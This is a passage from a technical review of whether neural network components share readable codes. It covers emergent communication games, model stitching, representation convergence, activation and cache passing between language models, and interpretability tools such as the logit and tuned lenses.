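Their explanation depends on how badly a replacement disrupts communication. After each replacement, success dropped to 20% with one receiver, the rate expected from guessing, but only to about 55% with two and about 82% with ten. Training also included a small bonus for varying the messages, which matters more when rewards are low. A sender whose only receiver has just been replaced therefore starts trying other messages, and may find a code that is easier to learn. A sender with ten receivers still gets most of its reward from the nine already trained on the old code, so the bonus does little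 to change its messages. This fits the earlier calculation, in which nine readers kept a representation from changing to suit a tenth.

The explanation also implies that the effect depends on the bonus. Li and Bowling report that when they halved the bonus, the sender explored too little for replacement to make a visible difference.

### Larger populations

People who invent a language in larger groups tend to make it more systematic, and several teams have looked for the same effect in networks. In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) paired senders and receivers at random from populations of different sizes. The objects had four properties with four possible values each, and the receiver had to name the value of every property. When all the networks learned at the same speed, larger populations did not produce more regular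 codes. The correlation between population size and topographic similarity, a measure of regularity, was −0.15.

In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) ran the game on large collections of photographs, with the receiver choosing among up to 1,024 candidates. They, too, found "little to no systematic benefit" from larger populations.

Rita and colleagues also varied how fast the networks learned by changing how often each one updated its weights. With two senders and two receivers, codes were more regular when the senders learned quickly and the receivers slowly. When every network was given a random speed, larger populations developed more regular codes, and topographic similarity rose by 22% on average between populations with 2 senders and 2 receivers and those with 20 of each. Rita and colleagues suggest that a larger mixed population is more likely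 to contain some very slow receivers, which force the senders to use a code that is easy to learn. If so, size matters only because it makes slow receivers more likely. Consistent with this, none of the larger populations did better than two senders and two receivers with well-chosen speeds.

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, offer a mathematical reason why size alone doesn't help. Let $\pi_i(m \mid x)$ be the probability that sender $i$ uses message $m$ for object $x$, and let $p(x)$ be how often the object comes up. If every receiver hears from all $N$ senders and learns as well as possible, it assigns object $x$ the probability

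$$\rho(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(m \mid x)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(m \mid y)}.$$

The receiver learns a combination of all the senders' codes. One sender could use the regular code in the table above while another used the same code with d, e and f in place of a, b and c, and the receiver would learn both. The senders only have to avoid using the same message for different objects. Training therefore pushes a population of any size towards the same kind of goal as a single pair.

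To fix this, Michel and colleagues grouped the networks into sender-receiver pairs and trained each receiver only on messages from its own sender. Each receiver therefore stopped adapting to the other senders. Those senders still earned a reward when it interpreted their messages correctly, so they had to adapt to it.

To test this, Michel and colleagues arranged 20 pairs in a ring, trained each pair only with its neighbours, and then tested senders with receivers they had not trained with. On photographs, ordinary training produced 97% accuracy between training partners and 5% between agents that had not trained together. The new method raised these to 99.8% and 96%. On objects with four properties of ten values each, it raised accuracy between agents that had not trained together from 8% to only 40%, and the results varied widely from pair to pair. They also report that larger populations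 developed more compositional codes under their method.

The 5% is a clear case of private codes. These networks understood their partners almost perfectly, and each code had more than one reader, but strangers could hardly use it. Separate agents, at least, can succeed without a code that outsiders can read.

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026), a more recent preprint by an independent researcher, combines several readers with replacement. Senders processed simulated videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing, and receivers had to work out from the messages which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. Each sender had three receivers at a time, and new ones replaced all three every 40 passes through the data. In 54% of 80 runs, the sender ended up using one symbol mainly for bounciness and the other mainly for friction.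 Without replacement, this happened in 20% of runs. The experiment introduced the three receivers and their replacement together, so we can't tell from this comparison whether having three receivers mattered.

Kaszyński found a much larger effect from adding senders. When the frames of each video were divided among three or four senders, every run produced a regular code. Kaszyński attributes this to the receiver having to combine independent messages, not to the extra symbols, because a single sender with a longer message produced regular codes in only 35% of runs. But that single sender had four symbols, while four senders with two symbols each had eight, so the paper is wrong to say that their capacity matched. The extra symbols may therefore explain part of the result.

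The paper has more convincing evidence that the receivers used the code as its structure suggests. Kaszyński took a sender with a regular code and trained new receivers to compare the bounciness of one ball with the friction of another. Blanking the first ball's bounciness symbol lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while blanking its friction symbol, which was irrelevant to the question, lowered it by only 0.4.

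### One codebook for all the parts of a network

In all these experiments, training determines the code. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization*, instead built a shared vocabulary into a single network. Like Pope, they expected a common format to speed up learning. They also expected it to let a component use its past experience when communicating with a new partner.

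Their method gives all the components one codebook, a list of $L$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_L$. When a component receives a message $h$, the network first cuts it into $G$ segments $s_1, \dots, s_G$ and replaces each segment with the nearest vector in the codebook:

$$s_i \;\to\; e_{o_i}, \qquad o_i = \arg\min_{j} \lVert s_i - e_j \rVert.$$

For example, suppose the codebook contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the message $(0.9, 0.2, -0.1, 1.1)$ is split into two segments. The nearest vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the message that arrives is $(1,0,0,1)$. Small amounts of noise in the original message don't change the one that arrives. A codebook of $L$ vectors still allows $L^G$ different messages of $G$ segments, or about $10^{22}$ with 30 vectors and 15 segments.

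The network learns the codebook together with its other parameters. One extra term in the error pulls the codebook vectors towards the segments that the components produce, and another pulls the segments towards the codebook vectors. The components therefore jointly shape the codebook, but the designers decided that there would be only one.

Liu and colleagues tried this in three kinds of network. One was a transformer that answered questions about pictures of simple shapes, where they applied it to the information passed between positions in the last two layers. With eight segments, accuracy rose from 57% to 63% on questions about three objects, from 76% to 88% on questions about two, and by one point from 98% on questions about a single object. The larger gains on questions about relations between objects make sense, because those questions require positions to exchange information.

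In a network that predicted movement in Atari games from unfamiliar starting points, the average score rose in all eight games. In Pong it more than doubled, from 0.14 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues count six of the improvements as statistically significant, but only five of their reported p-values are below the usual 5% threshold.

Using the codebook for communication also worked better than using it elsewhere in the network, such as on the inputs, which suggests that the format of the messages matters. But Liu and colleagues compared discrete messages with continuous ones, not a shared codebook with a separate one for each component, so the benefit may come from having a limited set of messages, whether or not the components share it. The gains in accuracy also don't show whether a person could work out what any vector in the codebook stands for.

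### How far the agents resemble layers

The games don't support the idea that having many readers is enough to make a code regular. Most of the changes that made codes more regular also made the readers' task harder. Kottur and colleagues took away the answerer's memory, Li and Bowling introduced untrained receivers, Rita and colleagues slowed the receivers down, and Michel and colleagues stopped them from adapting to other senders.

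Whether this carries over to the layers of a network depends on how limited a layer is as a reader. In one respect it is very limited, because each neuron computes only one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear step. Suppose a neuron must respond only to green objects, and its inputs indicate which symbol is in each position. With the regular code in the table, it needs only a positive weight on the input for "b in first place".

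With the irregular code, no weights will work. The green square and the green triangle have the messages "ba" and "ac", while the red triangle and the blue circle have "bc" and "aa". Both pairs contain the same symbols in the same positions, so their weighted sums add up to the same total. The neuron therefore can't have both green objects above its threshold and both of the others below it. A receiver in one of the games is a whole network with enough capacity to memorize the table, which a single neuron can't do. Layers therefore face a pressure toward regular codes that most agents don't. The pressure is weaker when several layers lie between writer and reader, since together they could memorize the table too.

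In other respects, private codes should be easier for layers to maintain than for agents. A layer keeps the same readers throughout ordinary training, and they adapt at every step. A sender usually learns only whether its message succeeded, whereas a layer gets a gradient that specifies how each of its activations should change to suit its readers. Kaszyński's senders are closer to layers in this respect, because the training method let gradients pass through the symbols. Language models that exchange hidden activations are closer still, because they don't need symbols.

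The readers in a network also differ more in the information they use. In most of the games, every receiver has to identify the whole object, so a serial number for each object works for all of them. Inside a network, one component may use only the colour and another only the shape, which should favour a code that represents the two separately. None of these experiments varied what the receivers had to identify while keeping their number fixed, so they may underestimate how much having many different readers makes a code more regular.

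The games are even weaker evidence about whether people could read the representations that layers produce. In most of them, the researchers chose the properties, such as colour and shape, and often gave them to the sender as separate inputs. A regular code in these games therefore preserves distinctions that people had already made. When Chaabouni and colleagues used photographs, which don't come with a complete list of properties, topographic similarity no longer predicted how well a code worked on new images.

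## Transplanted and stitched layers: can one network use another's representations?

Once a network is trained, researchers can cut it apart and give its lower layers new readers.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 categories. They then froze the first few layers, replaced all the layers above with untrained ones, and trained only the new layers on the same photographs and task. A good solution certainly existed, because the discarded layers could use the frozen layers' representations, so training only had to find that solution or an equally good one.

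When Yosinski and colleagues kept one or two layers, the new network matched the original, which had classified 62.5% of photographs correctly. Accuracy fell when they kept three, four or five layers, with the largest losses at four and five, and nearly recovered when they kept six or seven. The losses disappeared when the lower layers could keep learning along with the new ones.

Yosinski and colleagues attribute the losses to co-adaptation, in which components become tuned so closely to each other that neither works well with a replacement. Gradient descent found a good arrangement when all the layers were changing together, but couldn't find one again when half of them were frozen. Private codes between neighbouring layers would produce this result. But the effect is limited, since the new layers learned to use most of what the frozen ones produced, and the losses show only that the codes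 were hard to learn.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues designed dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to reduce this co-adaptation (*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, 2012). Because any of a neuron's partners may be switched off, the neuron has to be useful alongside many different combinations of others. Yosinski and colleagues used dropout only in the layers near the output, and the performance losses were largest below those layers. That would fit with dropout working as intended, but they gave a simpler explanation, that there is less to relearn near the output. They also didn't train a network without dropout for comparison.

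They also trained the new layers on a different task, the other 500 categories in the collection. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Transferring layers three to five reduced accuracy mainly because of co-adaptation, as the same-task experiment had shown, and transferring layers six and seven reduced it mainly because they had specialized in the old categories. Keeping all seven layers reduced accuracy by about 8% when the two sets of categories were similar, but by 25% when one set was man-made and the other natural. The first layer, which transfers best, is also one that people can read. In nearly all image networks, it learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever the task.

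### Joining two trained networks

Training several new layers gives the reader a lot of freedom. Stitching gives it much less, because both halves of the joined network stay as they are:

1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the lower layers of B and the upper layers of A.
3. Put a small connector between them, usually one that can only form weighted sums. For image networks it applies the same weighted sums at every location in the image.
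4. Train the connector, and nothing else, on A's task.
5. Compare the error of the joined network with that of A.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference between the two errors the stitching penalty. If $E$ stands for the error on A's task and $s$ for the connector, then

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s}\, E\left(B_{\text{lower}} \to s \to A_{\text{upper}}\right) - E(A).$$

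The first term is the lowest error possible when a permitted connector joins the lower layers of B to the upper layers of A. The second is the error of the intact network A.

The 90-degree turn from the argument about learning together shows what a connector is for. The original writer produced $(2, 1)$ and the turned one $(-1, 2)$, which the original readers misread. A connector can turn it back:

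$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The connector might learn to do the task by itself. To check, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of an untrained network to the upper layers of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when they replaced many layers, so the connector couldn't make up for lower layers that had learned nothing. They also found that retraining all of A's upper layers is too lenient a test, because it can fail to distinguish trained lower layers from random ones.

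Stitching goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014). Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the lower layers of AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with those of three other networks. The intact AlexNet misclassified 43% of photographs. The table gives the percentage that the joined networks misclassified.

| Layers replaced | Sender trained on the same photographs | Sender trained on photographs of places | Sender trained on both |
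|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 1–2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 1–3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 1–4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 1–5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a connector, the error was above 99%, close to guessing.

Bansal and colleagues got smaller penalties with newer networks. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights and training samples, stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error at any layer. When they stitched networks trained on unlabeled photographs to one trained with labels, the penalty stayed within about 5 points. A network trained on 10,000 pictures performed better with the lower layers of one trained on 25,000, and a narrow network performed better with those of a wide one, though not the other way round. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly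 the same representations.

However, the networks could use each other's representations only after translation. A low stitching penalty shows that some permitted connector works, which is a weaker property than being readable without one. The connector is trained on many labelled examples to suit one particular writer and one particular reader, so it is itself a co-adapted component. A low penalty therefore doesn't support the strong claim that components which never adapted to a writer can read its output, and the 99% error is evidence against that claim. Low penalties could still mean that separately trained networks hold the same information in a similar arrangement, which would let people apply what they had learned about one network to another.

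### Stitching networks that rely on different information

Early results suggested that stitching might be too easy. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that layers at very different depths could be joined, contrary to the initial expectation that each layer would be compatible only with a few at a similar depth.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they knew relied on different information. They trained the networks on pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with only the digit's shape predicting the label for one network and only the colour for another. They then connected the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the shape network and trained the connector on pictures in which each digit had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate on those pictures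 than the original shape network.

The colour network may have passed on some information about shape, even though its task did not require it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour instead of digits, and used such patches to train and test the connector as well. The receiver had learned only grey digits, on which it was 99% accurate. The joined network reached 100% accuracy on the patches at every layer.

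They then replaced the sender with artificial activations, which they scattered around a random point in activation space for each class. A receiver trained on digits could also use these, as could one trained on 1,000 categories of photographs. The photograph network reached 97% to 100% accuracy when they inserted the activations after its second block of layers, compared with 76% on real photographs. When they inserted them earlier, its accuracy stayed below 5%.

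Some linear algebra helps to explain these results. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the average activations that the sender produces for $n$ classes, and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the activations that would make the receiver give the $n$ answers. If no $c_i$ is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a matrix $W$ with

$$W c_i = t_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

whatever the targets are. Suppose the sender represents red as $(1,0)$ and green as $(0,1)$, while the receiver takes $(3,1)$ for a seven and $(1,2)$ for an eight. The connector

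$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

delivers red as a seven and green as an eight. If we swap its columns, red arrives as an eight. Smith and colleagues did much the same when they stitched a network to itself and trained the connector to shift every label by one, so that the receiver classified a seven as an eight. This also worked, especially in the later layers.

Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching probably succeeded because the sender's activations were already well clustered by class. When they scattered the artificial activations more widely, accuracy fell. The control with the untrained network rules out a connector that can sort inputs into classes, but not one that relabels inputs the sender has already sorted. This objection is most serious near the output, where trained networks have grouped their inputs by class. It is weaker for the early layers of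 image networks, which can be exchanged even though they have done little of this sorting.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as a real photograph does, though the receiver may respond to the two inputs quite differently. They then train the connector so that the joined network responds to the adjusted noise as the intact receiver would, and test the joined network on ordinary photographs. What the connector learned from the noise carries over to photographs if both networks are insensitive to the same differences between inputs. Otherwise, the connector learns to reproduce responses that are wrong for photographs.

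One of the senders had learned from images in which a coloured pixel revealed the category. Ordinary stitching made this network look very similar to a normal one in the deep layers, but under the stricter test the similarity quickly fell to chance. Two normal networks with different random starts scored much higher, though not as high as a network stitched to itself. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs resembled each other more than ordinary networks did, which suggests that the training method affects how similar networks become. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that no independent standard of similarity exists for checking such tests, and their experiments cover only image classification.

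### The case for convergence

In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) distinguish between bridging two systems' representations through a learned correspondence, as stitching does, and measuring how similar they already are. The best-known claim about convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, relies mainly on measurement. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow larger and learn from more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis and, if true, would supply much of what the argument from learning together lacks.

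Their main measure compares neighbours. Given a collection of photographs with captions, an image network finds the $k$ photographs it represents as most similar to photograph $i$, and a language model finds the $k$ captions most similar to caption $i$. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists,

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{\text{image}}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k},$$

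averaged over the collection. Rotating either representation leaves the neighbours unchanged, so the measure needs no connector. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs with $k = 10$ and found that more capable language models agreed more with image networks.

Work on text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage of text, points the same way. Jha and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from one network's code into another's without having any text in both codes. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, classify this as a use of cycle consistency, the requirement that a vector translated into the other code and back should return to where it started. Any reversible scrambling would meet this requirement, so the translated vectors must also resemble, as a collection, those the second network produces. This can single out the right translation only if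 the two collections have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes. Because such a method trains without labels, it can't match classes to each other arbitrarily, as the connectors in Smith and colleagues' experiments could, so its success is better evidence of a common structure than stitching is. But one network's embeddings remain unreadable to the other without translation.

Koepke and colleagues are also the strongest recent critics of the Platonic hypothesis. They point out that 1,024 pairs are very few. If a collection contains only a handful of cars, both networks will pick those as the neighbours of any car. With millions of pictures, the image network can pick cars in the same pose, while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but the two sets of neighbours no longer match.

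Koepke and colleagues measured this effect with an image network and a language model. With the original 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$, the two scored 0.135, so on average they shared about 1.4 of their ten neighbours. When neighbours were drawn from 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008, or less than a tenth of a neighbour. This is still far above chance, but two fully converged representations would agree at every scale. Agreement held steady only when $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of its size. Agreement tended to improve with stronger language models, but this trend levelled off among recent ones, and scores fell further when a picture could have several valid captions. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks agree on broad categories but organize the details within each category differently.

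Other critics found problems with the similarity measures. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues compared similarity scores with scores obtained after randomly shuffling which items belong together. After this correction, measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with network size, but neighbour-based measures continued to rise. They took this to mean that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how near. Koepke and colleagues doubt that the remaining agreement is local, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand items mostly reflect broad categories.

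These criticisms mainly concern networks that learn from different kinds of data. When Koepke and colleagues compared networks of the same kind, agreement remained high in large collections. Parts of a single network are closer to this case because they all learn from the same data. The results are less encouraging for human readers, since the broad categories on which networks agree are often ones that people have words for, whereas a concept that nobody could name might well lie in the details on which the networks differ.

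### Language models that pass activations to each other

When several language models work on a problem together, they usually exchange text. Any model can read text without an adapter, and people can read it too. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that text may not be the best format for the models. The paper proposes running one model partway, passing its activations to a second model, and letting the second model finish. This saves computation because the first model doesn't have to write out a message word by word.

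Many recent systems pass on a model's key-value cache. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. An attention head at a later position compares its query vector with the keys and takes a sum of the values, weighted by how well each token's key matches the query. The cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

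*KVMARK* (2026) describes LatentMAS as passing the whole cache, from every layer, to another agent with the same architecture, which continues as if it had processed the text itself, without an adapter. *Agent Primitives* (2026) uses a similar method and restricts it to agents that run the same language model. This is unsurprising when the agents are copies of one model, because the attention heads that read the cache have the same weights as the heads that were trained with the layers that write it. Even a code that no other model could read would work just as well. If the agents share an architecture but have different weights, only the length of the vectors is guaranteed to match, and AlexNet's 99% error shows that this may not be nearly enough.

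Different models generally need a learned translation to use each other's representations, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes. Cache-to-Cache, for example, trains adapters that merge the caches of two models after both have read the same input. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which each model has evidence that the other lacks. Its method, XKV, leaves both models unchanged and writes the translated message into the cache that the receiver's attention heads already use, which amounts to stitching at many layers at once.

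Some methods need no training. CacheFuse, the method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026), has two models of different sizes read the same prompt and then blends their caches, which must have the same shape:

$$C_{\text{blend}} = (1-\theta)\, C_{\text{receiver}} + \theta\, C_{\text{sender}},$$

with one number $\theta$ for all layers. But unless $\theta$ is 1, the receiver keeps part of its own cache, so a good answer from the blend wouldn't show that it could read the sender's cache alone. StateBridge comes closer to showing this. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), it aligns the last-layer activations of different models with an orthogonal map, that is, a rotation or reflection, and needs no training to do so. If this works widely, the codes of those models differ in little more than the kind of turn in the two-number example. It would still be a translation,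 though a much more restricted one than a connector trained on a task.

It's uncertain how much these systems gain over text. The clearest benefit is speed, since a receiver that gets a cache doesn't have to process the sender's text from the beginning. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites reports that trained channels improve results on reasoning tests, but also a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which hidden messages matched text and never did better. It also cites a causal audit by Zhang and Emu (2026), who found that overall accuracy doesn't show how much the hidden message contributed. Two agents can seem to communicate while very little passes between them. One test would be to replace the message with activations from an unrelated question and see whether the receiver's answer changes. A person could also check a text message by reading it, but reading activations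 requires a probe or another network trained to put them into words.

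## The residual stream: a channel that all layers of a transformer share

In the image networks of the last section, a layer could use something computed five layers earlier only if every layer in between passed it on. Transformers instead keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector rather than replacing it.

### How layers read and write

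A transformer layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, made of ordinary neurons, works on each token separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer as

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \text{FeedForward}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)).$$

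Here $h_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and Norm rescales it to a standard size. Each part multiplies the rescaled stream by its input weights, does its computation, and uses its output weights to turn the result into a vector as long as the stream, which it then adds. The stream starts out as the token's embedding, $h_0$. Let $c_l$ stand for everything layer $l$ adds, and $a_n$ for what the attention heads of layer $n$ add. A neuron in the feed-forward part of layer $n$ with input weights $u$ then reads, apart from the rescaling,

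$$u \cdot \hat{h}_n = u \cdot h_0 + u \cdot c_0 + u \cdot c_1 + \dots + u \cdot c_{n-1} + u \cdot a_n.$$

Each earlier layer adds its own term to the residual stream. Suppose layer 2 adds $(4, 0, 0)$ to a stream of three numbers, and layers 3 to 19 and the attention heads of layer 20 change only the last two numbers. A neuron in layer 20 with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ still reads the 4, as if the neuron came directly after layer 2.

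A layer can also remove information, for example by adding $(-4, 0, 0)$. Csordás and colleagues found signs of this in the language model Llama 3.1 70B. In much of the first half of the network, layers tended to add vectors that pointed against the stream's current vector, which suggests they were erasing information. From about the middle onwards, they tended to add vectors that pointed along it, strengthening what was already there.

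The stream restricts the freedom to change codes, which came up in the argument about learning together. If one layer started to write "cat" along a new direction, it would no longer match the other layers that write or read "cat" in the stream. But two layers can still use a direction that no other layer reads, because every later layer receives everything written to the stream but can use only what it has the weights to read.

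### One attention head reading another

The best-known case of one component reading another's output through the stream is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given text of the form A B ... A, it predicts B, so after "brown fox and brown" it should predict "fox".

Suppose the stream has six numbers. The first three hold the current token, with "brown" as $(1,0,0)$, "fox" as $(0,1,0)$ and "and" as $(0,0,1)$. The last three start at zero.

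1. A head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it, and copies that position's token into the last three numbers.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the final position from the current token, which gives $(1,0,0)$ for "brown".
3. It forms its keys from the last three numbers at every position. The products of the query with the keys show where the previous token was "brown".
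4. It copies the current token from the matching position to the final one.

| Position | Current token | Previous token, written by the early head | Match with "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: brown | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2: fox | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3: and | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 4: brown | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

If the head multiplies the matches by 10 before converting them to attention weights, position 2 gets 99.99% of the weight. If it then writes "fox" with strength 3, the first three numbers at the final position become $(1, 3, 0)$, and "fox" has the highest score.

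*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough, because "fox" and the second "brown" have nothing in common until the early head has run. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) says real induction heads are probably messier than this, but researchers have found similar heads in models of nearly every size.

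The early head only has to write the previous token in a format that the induction head can read. If it wrote the token in a rotated form, the induction head's key weights could undo the rotation, and no other component would have to change. Induction heads therefore show that components read each other's outputs across layers, but not that they use a shared format.

Heads in different models exchange different information to do the same job. In GPT-2, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. In the example, it would write "position 1" at the second "brown". The later head shifts that position forward by one, attends to position 2, and copies "fox". A later head built to read a token's name could not use a position. People can understand both versions, but only after researchers have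 worked out which one a model uses.

### More messages than dimensions

In the example, each of the two messages had three numbers to itself. A real stream has to simultaneously hold everything that later layers need, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that its width may be an important bottleneck. Superposition, in which concepts have overlapping directions, lets the stream hold more.

For example, four numbers can carry six concepts if each concept uses a different pair:

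| Concept | Activations |
|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| tax | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| red | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| anger | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Paris | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

A neuron with weights $(1,1,0,0)$, a bias of −1 and a ReLU reads "cat" without error as long as only one concept is present. It outputs $2 - 1 = 1$ for "cat", $1 - 1 = 0$ for the four concepts that share one number with "cat", and 0 for "Paris". If "cat" and "Paris" occur together, the activations are $(1,1,1,1)$, and the neurons for all six concepts output 1. The code works well if such combinations are rare.

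A person who looked only at the first number would see it rise for cats, taxes and Tuesdays, and might conclude that it meant nothing. Olah calls neurons that behave like this polysemantic. He expects concepts to line up with single neurons in many layers, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. No such function acts on the individual numbers of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect any of them to have a meaning of its own, even if the stream has enough dimensions to give each concept its own. The next layer reads directions in the stream, so a person who wants to interpret the stream has to find those directions.

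A concept spread over many neurons needn't be in superposition. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a representation combines independent properties, as the regular code for coloured shapes did. Composition and superposition differ in how well they generalize and in what a weighted sum can compute from them. A network has to trade one off against the other.

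### Reading the stream as words

At the end of the network, a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns the stream into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, proposed applying it early. This is the logit lens,

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U,$$

which gives the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. In the induction example, the first three numbers at the final position are $(1,0,0)$ before the induction head runs, so the lens returns "brown", the word that is already there. Afterwards they are $(1,3,0)$ and it returns "fox".

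In GPT-2, the logit lens's predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works less well on other models. On a sample text, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often just the input token.

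Those layers may not have worked out a prediction yet, or they may hold one in a different code from the last layer's. To find out, Belrose and colleagues trained a small translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The tuned lens trains a translator for each layer to match the model's own final predictions rather than the true next token, which makes the translator less likely to learn information the model lacks. It gave sensible predictions where the logit lens had failed, and was more accurate in every model family tested. Some of the logit lens's failures therefore came from how layers encode information. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with little loss, but did worse on layers whose activations were less similar. The encoding seems to change gradually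 with depth, so neighbouring layers share most of it.

Belrose and colleagues point out that the tuned lens is a form of stitching, because it joins a middle layer of a network to the same network's output. Its translator, like any trained connector, might pick up information that the network doesn't use. To test for this, they removed the directions the lens relied on most, and found that these also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

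Both lenses show words, but only as predictions of the next token. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, trained linear probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens's predictions were still very uncertain. Someone using only the logit lens would have missed this information, even though a weighted sum was enough to extract it.

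### Whether layers write in token embeddings

Pope cited as evidence for shared formats that feed-forward layers reuse the input embeddings of the words they promote. He thought this would be very surprising if networks used the shortest possible encoding.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. Some models use the same vectors for input embeddings and the unembedding. The score of a word with embedding $e$ is then $h \cdot e$, apart from the rescaling, and adding $\delta$ to the stream changes the score by $\delta \cdot e$. A layer that raises the score directly has to write at least partly along $e$, because the designers built the output that way. In a model with separate vectors, it would have to write at least partly along the word's output vector instead.

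A layer could still use another code and rely on later layers to translate it, so it matters where in the network the reuse begins. Lad and colleagues looked for "prediction neurons", feed-forward neurons whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a few particular tokens. Across 16 models, these neurons began to appear around the middle of the network and were most common at about 85% of its depth. Even in the Phi models, which had far more of them than GPT-2 or Pythia, they made up at most about 15% of the neurons in a layer. About another 25% were suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens.

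Pope's evidence therefore holds for a minority of neurons, mostly in the second half of the network, and doesn't extend to the early layers. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer converts token embeddings into a different code that the rest of the network uses. If they're right, the network's shared code already differs from the input embeddings by the second layer.

### Running layers in the wrong order

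If the middle layers share a format, each should be able to use input from a layer other than the one directly before it. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformer Layers as Painters* on trained models, mainly Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They skipped middle layers, reversed or randomized their order, and ran them in parallel on the same input, averaging the results. In the main experiments, they did not retrain Llama 2 after these changes.

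Performance fell gradually as Sun and colleagues changed more layers. Running the layers in random order did less damage than reversing them, and both did less than skipping them, so the layers were still useful in the wrong place. The first few and last few layers were the exception. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did by far the most damage and quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing. The researchers conclude that the middle layers share a format but perform different functions.

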